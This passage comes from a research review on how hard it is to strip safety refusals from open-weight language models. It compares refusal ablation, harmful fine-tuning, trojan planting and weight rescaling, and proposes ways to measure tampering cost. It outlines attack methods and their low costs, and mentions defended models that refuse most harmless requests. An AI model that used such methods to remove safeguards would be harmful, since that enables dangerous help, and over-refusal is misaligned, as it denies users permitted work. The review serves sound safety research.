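| Gemma | 88.3 → 89.3 | 61.4 → 66.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo | 83.2 → 84.1 | 21.5 → 58.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small | 55.7 → 73.6 | 14.5 → 13.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Small Qwen | 72.1 → 88.5 | 24.8 → 42.1 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

After direction-based removal, the newer models kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. After optimisation-based removal, they kept between 26 points less and 34 points more.

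### Which differences are more than noise

The searches make random choices, and Young ran each one only once for the four main pairs. Repeating all ten edits of the small pair with new random choices changed the refusal rate by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. In the repeat runs, the small pair's 14-point increase after optimisation-based removal disappeared.

Young estimated from these repeats that a single edit has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two edits has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, so a gap between two single edits needs to be about 26 points, or two standard deviations, to be distinguishable from chance. Averaging three methods reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 7.5 points, which makes the OLMo increase of 37 points very hard to attribute to chance.

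The large changes after optimisation-based removal in Qwen and Gemma are less certain, because each is based on one edit per model. They stand out from the noise if it is the same at every refusal rate, but not if it is smaller near 0% and 100% than in between. Only the OLMo increase stood out under both assumptions, and even that result assumes that the larger models vary no more between runs than the small ones did.

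In Gemma, the 4.7-point increase in the refusal that remained after direction-based removal came entirely from Young's malicious-code prompts. The newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on those prompts and 7 points less on the public sets. The public sets alone would suggest that the newer Gemma was easier to edit.

### The OLMo case

Olmo 3.1 is the best candidate for a model that became harder to edit by accident. It refused about as often as OLMo 2 before editing, but nearly three times as often after direction-based removal. WildGuard, which judged the refusals, comes from the same developer as OLMo, and both models' training data included prompts from WildGuard's dataset, so the judge may not be fully independent. With a second judge, the refusal rate after removal was still 32 points higher for Olmo 3.1 than for OLMo 2.

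Young mentions more varied refusals as one possible cause, but did not measure them. Labunets had found in a much smaller OLMo 2 model that refusals with more varied openings were harder to ablate. When that model learned to refuse with eight different openings, ablation lowered its refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points, depending on the stage of training. With 16 openings, the largest drop was 37.5 points. The model was most vulnerable when its refusal rate first reached its maximum, and became less so as training continued. A developer could therefore make refusal harder to ablate by training on more varied refusals or training for longer, even without thinking about tampering.

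However, Olmo 3.1 resisted only one kind of edit. Optimisation-based removal left it refusing 10.8% of prompts, slightly less than its predecessor. Someone else had already published an edited version that refused 0.7%, with average capability within a point of the original. Across the main models, a direction-based search took a median of 18 minutes on one GPU, and an optimisation-based search took 81 minutes. An attacker who had to switch methods would therefore need about an hour more machine time.

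### Why resistance does not prove redundancy

Redundancy could produce the OLMo pattern. If several pathways wrote refusal along different directions, the model would still refuse after losing one direction, but an edit that changes many directions at once could stop it from refusing. Several other factors would also make a model look harder to edit.

The simplest explanation is that the newer model refused more to begin with. Suppose an edit lowers an older model's refusal rate from 60% to 30% and a newer one's from 80% to 40%. The newer model still refuses 10 points more often, but the edit removed half of each model's refusals. Three of the five newer models started 13 to 18 points higher than their predecessors. Young therefore calculated what share of each model's original refusals survived. After direction-based removal, this share was 43 points higher in the newer OLMo model than in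 the older one. In Qwen, Gemma and Mistral Small, the share differed between the older and newer models by less than 7 points in either direction, which is within the noise.

Architecture can also make the refusal direction harder to remove. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output, which can restore part of the removed direction. For example, if the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an edited layer produces (4, −3), the dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the output has no component along that direction. If the model then doubles the second number, the layer adds (4, −6), and the dot product becomes −2.4, so the output has a component along the direction again.

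When Young corrected one direction-based method for this effect, refusal fell by a further 20 points in Gemma 4 and 7.5 points in Olmo 3.1, compared with 3 to 4 points in their predecessors. Rescaling therefore caused part of the newer models' apparent resistance to that method. But it explains little of the gap between the two OLMo models, which the correction only narrowed from 61 points to 57.

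An edit can also fail because the attacker has a bad estimate of the direction. Removing the difference in means from Gemma 4 left it refusing 90.1% of harmful prompts, slightly more than before the edit, but optimisation-based removal left it refusing only 0.6%. Other researchers have attributed similar failures in Gemma 3 to a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. These can dominate the difference in means, much like the decoys that Muhamed and colleagues add on purpose.

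This may not be what happened in Gemma 4. Young found unusually large rescaling factors, which could amplify such numbers, in both Gemma models, but they were more common in Gemma 2, where the same method did reduce refusal. Young did not measure the activations, so the cause is still unknown.

Self-repair in later layers is another possible explanation, which Young did not measure. The two Qwen pairs also differ in how their attention layers work, and all the pairs differ in training data. A more direct test of redundancy would be to remove refusal directions from Olmo 3.1 one after another and check whether the model still refuses after each removal, as Coalson and Hong did with their own models.

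### One recipe on 24 models

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) make a broader but less careful comparison in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. They estimated a refusal direction by contrasting requests for attacks with educational questions about the same subjects, then applied one fixed procedure to 24 open-weight models ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters.

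Model size did not predict how far refusals fell. They fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3 8B but only 1.4 points in Qwen3 14B. They fell by 22.8 points in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 and not at all in the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. General knowledge scores barely changed in any of the models.

Hadetskyi and colleagues name training method and architecture as the best predictors. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, typically lost about 30 points. They report a loss of only 5 to 8 points for models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of a model's own answers. But Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, both trained with GRPO, fall outside that range. All six GRPO models in the study are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of GRPO from the effects of Alibaba's other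 choices in building them.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), were more resistant to editing on average than other models, though the two groups overlapped a lot. Hadetskyi and colleagues think this is because refusal is spread over many experts and layers. They found that editing a few layers, which had been enough in some older models, often no longer worked well. This is probably the best evidence that refusal has become less compact in at least one sense. Being spread out isn't the same as being redundant, though, because many layers can still write along one direction.

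A fixed recipe can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the model's defences. The recipe had almost no effect on the Mistral Small model in this study, but Young's best direction-based edit left the closely related Mistral Small 3.2 refusing only 4% of harmful prompts. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusal from the models they call resistant, but those tools remove it on every subject.

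On their own test set, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused all requests for explicit content and 44% to 88% of requests in the other categories. On prompts from public benchmarks, cybersecurity refusals fell only from 88% to 51%. The edit seems to have worked best on requests like those used to estimate the direction.

Such a clean separation was rare. Across all 24 models, refusals of misinformation requests fell by 22 points on average, while refusals of cybersecurity requests, the intended target, fell by 15.5 points. Still, the Kimi K2 result shows that an overall refusal rate can hide a nearly complete loss of refusals in one subject, and an attacker who only wants help with hacking doesn't need to remove any others.

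### What the instruments miss

Hadetskyi and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Young's search tool did much the same when choosing edits, so its keyword counts could be compared with WildGuard's judgements. Over the 42 models edited in the main runs, the two methods' averages differed by only half a point. For individual models they differed by 7 points on average, but the errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

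A 7-point error is larger than the difference between the newer and older Gemma models after direction-based removal. Some errors were much larger. After optimisation-based removal, keyword matching classified 22.3% of Gemma 4's replies as refusals, while WildGuard classified only 0.6% as refusals. Edited models often answer a request and add a warning that the activity is illegal or harmful, and keyword matching can count that warning as a refusal.

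Either measure could be wrong, because no human checked Young's labels. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), people did label 200 of the 2,000 replies. Of the replies from the main edited models that WildGuard did not count as refusals, it judged only 56% harmful, and another classifier judged only 75% harmful.

First-token drift was a poor guide to whether an edited model still worked. Most of Young's edits did little damage, with average changes on five capability tests ranging from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. But after the edit that corrected for rescaling, Gemma 4 lost 21.4 points on average and 53 points on one programming test, even though its drift was only 0.061. Across 56 edited models, first-token drift had essentially no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03). Drift measured over whole answers correlated more strongly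 (−0.48).

This makes sense, since a program can begin normally and go wrong later. If an edit leaves the first token alone, first-token drift is zero. But if the same edit adds a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each of the next 100 tokens, only about 37% of programs (0.99¹⁰⁰) will avoid an added mistake.

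## How the cost of tampering can be measured

Researchers report the cost of tampering in examples, minutes, training steps, dollars or failed attempts, and few studies report all of these. The table compares the main attacks. The figures for removing refusal come mostly from Young's searches, but the prompt count comes from Kuo and colleagues' *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. The next two rows describe ROME and BadEdit, and the last describes TamperBench, the test suite by Hossain and colleagues.

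| Attack | Data | Weights changed | Computation | Search | Skill | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal | 256 prompts, no answers | Low-rank change to each edited matrix, often rank one | About 18 minutes on one GPU | 100 versions of the edit | One command | Usually under 5 points |
| Rewriting a fact | One statement and some ordinary text | Rank-one change to one matrix | Under 10 seconds | None, with known settings | Specialised code | Perplexity up from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen 2.5 7B |
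| Planting a trojan | 15 examples | Changes to three layers | 2 to 6 minutes | None, with known settings | Specialised code | 0.2 points on an unrelated test |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 1,350 examples | All weights, or a low-rank change | Up to 1,024 steps per trial | 40 trials | Ordinary training software | At most a tenth of the MMLU-Pro score, by rule |

These rows don't show which attack takes the fewest resources, because each one achieves something different. The trojan figures come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and the same method did much worse on newer models. The fine-tuning row lists what the researchers allowed, but a few dozen examples can be enough. "Known settings" means someone else has already done the search for them.

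The share of weights changed is a poor measure of the cost of tampering, because fine-tuning can change every weight in a model in a few minutes with ordinary software. Computing power doesn't distinguish the attacks well either, since they all need so little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to reach any significant threshold for regulating modified models.

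### A definition

A comparison needs a fixed goal. Let h be a level of harm, such as answering 50% of harmful test requests, and let c be the least capability that the attacker will accept. Let A be the set of attacks that someone has tried on the model. Then

tampering cost(h, c) = the smallest amount spent by any attack in A that leaves harm at h or above and capability at c or above

Suppose testers try three attacks:

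| Attack | Cost | Harmful requests answered (%) | Capability kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | 80 | 50 |
| Second | $5 | 60 | 95 |
| Third | $40 | 90 | 98 |

If the attacker wants the model to answer half of harmful requests (the harm level, h) and keep 90% of its original capability (c), tampering costs $5. Raising h to 85% raises the cost to $40. If h stays at 50% but the attacker accepts a c of 40%, the cost falls to $2. A tampering cost of $5 therefore means little without h, c and the list of attacks.

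Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computation and effort among the units used to measure the cost of tampering. A defence can look strong in one unit and weak in another. They note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also consider it unclear how much the need for training data would hinder an attacker.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a stricter definition that covers only fine-tuning. They count the weight updates an attack needs to lower the loss on harmful examples to a set level, then take the smallest count over a family of attacks. This is precise but leaves out any work before the first update, which an estimate in dollars or hours would have to include.

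### Why a measured cost is only an upper bound

The true tampering cost is a minimum over every possible attack, and testers can only take the minimum over the attacks they try. If someone finds a $1 attack that meets the conditions in the example, the measured cost falls from $5 to $1. A new attack that costs $100 changes nothing. Trying more attacks can therefore lower the measured cost but never raise it. Testers can show that a model is cheap to tamper with, but they can't show by testing that it is expensive. (Even the upper bound depends on correct measurements, and a judge that mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones can make the cost look too low.)

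Rosati and colleagues tested models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose developers had removed text about biological threats from the training data. They fine-tuned the filtered model and an unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, with 293 updates each. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions, and the unfiltered one reached 68.9%. When they rescaled some of the filtered model's attention weights without changing its outputs and repeated the fine-tuning, it reached 69.3%. The rescaling took one pass over those weights and no extra data.

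A toy model shows how two models with the same output can learn at different speeds. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1, so they cannot be distinguished by testing the output. But a small training step changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second model therefore learns about 50 times as fast at the same step size.

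Rosati and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite support their suggestion that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this effect is taken into account. On questions held out from training, rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. They ran each attack three times with plain gradient descent, and other optimisers may respond differently to rescaling. The original experiments also went on for 10,000 steps. Still, rescaling takes little compute, and it removed more than half of the gap measured in earlier tests, none of which had included it.

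Rosati and colleagues also prove that a model cannot be certified just by showing that it contains no information about the harmful task. They construct a model whose internal representation is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the right answers, but a single training step restores the behaviour. The step works because the features needed to compute the answers are still present one layer below. A guarantee would have to limit how fast the model can learn, as well as what information it contains at release.

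The measured cost of tampering also tends to be lower in independent tests. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. DDO similarly did well against one estimate of the refusal direction but failed after five estimates.

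*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats fine-tuning tests as necessary before release, and says that a worst-case analysis also has to cover steering, editing, pruning, compression, distillation, merging with other models and planting backdoors. Some attacks don't change the weights. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer. An attacker who can get the same help this way has no reason to edit the weights, although this method isn't tampering in the sense used here.

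### Reading a cost from a budget table

Kuo and colleagues published some of the few figures on how an attacker's success depends on their budget. The attacker can use a limited number of the paper's 96 versions of refusal ablation, chosen either at random or by their performance on a separate validation set. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails for Llama 3.1 8B, defended with SEAM or TAR.

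| Versions used | SEAM, chosen on validation data (%) | TAR, chosen on validation data (%) | SEAM, chosen at random (%) | TAR, chosen at random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 69 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 70 | 15 | 26 | 15 |
| 20 | 72 | 21 | 39 | 19 |
| 96 | 73 | 26 | 73 | 26 |

The cost of reaching 50% can be found by reading down a column until the figure reaches 50%. Against SEAM, an attacker with validation data needs only one version, while an attacker who picks versions at random needs more than 20 and at most 96. No number of versions in the table reaches 50% against TAR, so its cost by this method is above 96 versions, if any number is enough.

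The first attacker to break SEAM needs more compute than the single successful version uses, because they must try the candidates on the validation data to learn which one to use. Later attackers on the same model can skip that search.

The success rates also measure different things at different budgets. The 69% for five versions is the success rate for an attacker who keeps five edited models and uses whichever one complies. Only the first row gives the rate for a single model that an attacker could save and share. Against SEAM, the four extra versions add just 11 percentage points.

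Larger models didn't need a larger search. Twenty random versions achieved 65% of the full search's success rate against SEAM in a 1-billion-parameter model, 46% in a 3-billion-parameter model and 53% in an 8-billion-parameter model. But the full search covered 48 versions in the smallest model and 96 in the largest.

The capability condition matters just as much. After one preselected edit, the SEAM model scored 61.5 on MMLU and the TAR model 48.4, whereas the original Llama scored 68.0 before any defence or attack. If the edited model must keep 90% of the original's score, the floor is 61.2. SEAM passes by 0.3 points, so its cost is still one edit. TAR fails the condition even before an attack, since the defended model scores only 47.4. If the floor is instead 90% of the defended model's own score, both edited models pass easily. The first floor is better for judging what an attacker gains.

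The result for TAR also depends on the judge and on which requests are selected. If we use the 83% success rate from Kuo and colleagues' second test of ablation, reaching 50% against TAR takes no more than a full search.

### Low harm from a damaged model

A harm score alone can rank a broken model as the safest. To prevent this, Brugere and colleagues combine harm with the quality of the defended model:

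score = (1 − average harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU with defence / MMLU without)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that answer the question. Taking the smallest of the three middle terms prevents a low refusal rate from offsetting gibberish.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal aliases had less average harm over five attacks than INSEP, at 0.063 against 0.075. The lowest of INSEP's three quality measures was 0.936, and it lost nothing on MMLU:

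0.925 × 0.936 × 1 = 0.866

With refusal aliases, only 52.7% of replies answered the question, and the MMLU score fell from 0.782 to 0.663, which is 84.8% of the original:

0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.419

The published scores, 0.864 and 0.416, are slightly lower because Brugere and colleagues calculated a score for each training run and then averaged them. The undefended model scored 0.471, so by this measure refusal aliases were worse than no defence. The score for refusal aliases also varied much more between training runs, with a standard error of 0.197 compared with 0.016 for INSEP, so a developer who trained only one copy could have got a very different impression.

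The same thing happened in other models. Latent adversarial training lowered harm to 0.003 in Llama 3.2 1B, but that model refused 86% of harmless requests. Every defence except INSEP scored worse than no defence on at least one of the eight models tested. Brugere and colleagues both developed INSEP and chose the scoring formula, so INSEP's first place deserves some caution. The examples of damage don't depend on the formula's weighting.

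An average over attacks can also hide a weakness. Abliteration-resistant tuning scored 0.607 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Its harm under the automated search was 0.598, and replacing the average in the formula with this worst case lowers the score to about 0.38. INSEP's score falls much less, from 0.864 to 0.776. An attacker needs only one attack to work, so the lower figure is closer to the protection the defence actually gives.

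The score is useful for choosing between defences, but it isn't a tampering cost, because the formula contains no budget. A defence also loses points if it makes the released model worse, whereas under a tampering cost, a defence gains if the model gets worse only when someone attacks it.

### TamperBench

The 21 models in TamperBench's main comparison have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and five of them include a published defence. Six of the nine attacks are forms of harmful fine-tuning, two fine-tune on harmless text to imitate accidental tampering, and one optimises the model's input vectors without changing its weights.

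For each fine-tuning attack, the result is the most harmful of 40 trials, excluding any that exceed the limit on lost capability (a tenth of the model's MMLU-Pro score). The harm score depends on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack, which combined harmful fine-tuning with wording from jailbreak prompts, averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method.

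Larger models weren't more resistant to tampering either. In a smaller test with 30 trials, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B to a score of 0.93 and Qwen3 32B to 0.86, while the 8-billion-parameter versions had reached 0.83 and 0.81 in the main comparison. The smallest models scored lower because their answers were less useful, but after the attacks they refused about as rarely as larger ones.

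Without the limit on lost capability, the search made Qwen3 8B look very harmful with a form of fine-tuning that cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. But the limit is slightly imprecise because Hossain and colleagues used only 560 questions. A score near 45% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the largest permitted drop is 4.5 points, so some trials probably passed or failed by chance.

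One of their experiments shows that a defence can seem successful if it is tested only against a weak attack. They tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak form of fine-tuning, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. This lowered the harm score of Qwen3 8B after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or above, whichever defence and settings they used.

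TamperBench also helps show whether ReFAT did badly in Brugere and colleagues' tests only because they had retrained it themselves. Hossain and colleagues used weights released by ReFAT's developers, and after malicious attacks the model refused roughly 10% of the time, about the same as the undefended Llama 3 8B. TAR still refused 38% of the time, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

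TamperBench is limited as a test of redundancy in two ways. Its nine attacks don't include refusal ablation, the attack that redundancy should hinder most. It also measures the harm an attacker can achieve with a fixed budget, whereas the cost of tampering is the budget needed to reach a given level of harm. Recording the harm after each of the 40 trials would provide both measurements, because it would show how many trials an attacker typically needs to pass a given level.

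### A developer's test before release

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how harmful experts could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

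The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Only mild tuning was needed to reduce refusals to nearly 0%, and scores on general benchmarks held up. Then they tried to increase the model's dangerous abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges that involve breaking into a system.

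The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a "High" model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the others. It also scored lower than o3 in hacking, where no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

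OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

In this test, further training was the expensive part of the attack, but it added surprisingly little. The model's existing abilities limited the harm more than its safeguards did. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and further training improved its results by no more than the margin of error.

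Like a measured cost of tampering, the estimate bounds the true value from only one side. Testers with a better attack might have found more harm, so the result is a lower bound on the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and their tools fairly simple. They also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models they had not fine-tuned, which understates how dangerous those models could become. The estimate can also go out of date, because attackers can return to the same weights years later with better data and tools.

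Adversarial fine-tuning is still a much more informative test than counting how often the unmodified model refuses. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this before release.

### An experiment on redundancy

None of these tests varies the number of refusal pathways while keeping everything else the same. An experiment that did so could start with one base model and train four versions, with one, two, four and eight pathways, using the same data and number of training steps for each. A fifth version would go through the same training with random directions blocked instead of refusal directions. If it turned out to be just as hard to tamper with, the resistance would be due to the extra refusal training rather than redundancy.

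Ten rounds of fail-closed training don't seem to have produced ten working pathways, so the researchers would need to check that the pathways exist. For each pathway, they could remove all the others and see whether the model still refuses. They should count only the pathways that pass this test.

All five versions should also start with the same rates of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so that a higher starting refusal rate isn't mistaken for resistance to tampering. The researchers should record the probability of refusal as well as the number of refusals, since two models that both refuse 99% of the time can differ in how close they are to complying.

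They would then attack every version in four ways:

| Attack | What to measure | If redundancy raises the cost | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing all the directions found in training at once | Refusal and capability left | Refusal falls only with heavy damage | Refusal collapses with little damage |
| Estimating and removing a new direction repeatedly | Rounds needed to reach 50% harm | More pathways need more rounds | One or two rounds are always enough |
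| Harmful fine-tuning | Steps needed to reach 50% harm | Steps or damage increase with pathways | Steps and damage stay level |
| Writing a stronger signal over refusal | Strength needed, and capability left | A stronger signal does more damage | The signal works with little damage |

The first two attacks need a control in which the researchers remove the same number of random directions. Removing eight directions from a model may harm it whatever they represent, and without the control that damage could be mistaken for a benefit of redundancy.

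Chance is a serious problem at this scale. By Young's estimate of the noise in a single edit, the difference between two versions, each averaged over m independent runs, has a standard deviation, in points, of

9.2 × √(2/m)

Each version needs seven runs to bring the standard deviation of the difference down to 5 points or less, so that a ten-point difference is at least two standard deviations. Three training runs with three attack runs on each would give nine, the design Brugere and colleagues used for several of their attacks. These nine runs aren't fully independent, because attacks on the same trained model share its quirks, so adding training runs would be better than adding attacks.

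Five versions, nine runs and four attacks make 180 searches. If each took 81 minutes, the median for Young's slower method, the total would be 243 hours on one GPU. Fine-tuning would probably take longer, but even several times that total would be well below the 5,200 hours that Coalson and Hong used for their project.

The results should include the successful attack that requires the least effort, as well as the average. Suppose that repeated estimation takes two minutes per pathway, while fine-tuning takes ten minutes regardless of the number of pathways. With eight pathways, the two attacks take 16 and 10 minutes, an average of 13. With sixteen, they take 32 and 10 minutes, an average of 21. Doubling the pathways raises the average by more than half, even though an attacker can still succeed in ten minutes by fine-tuning.
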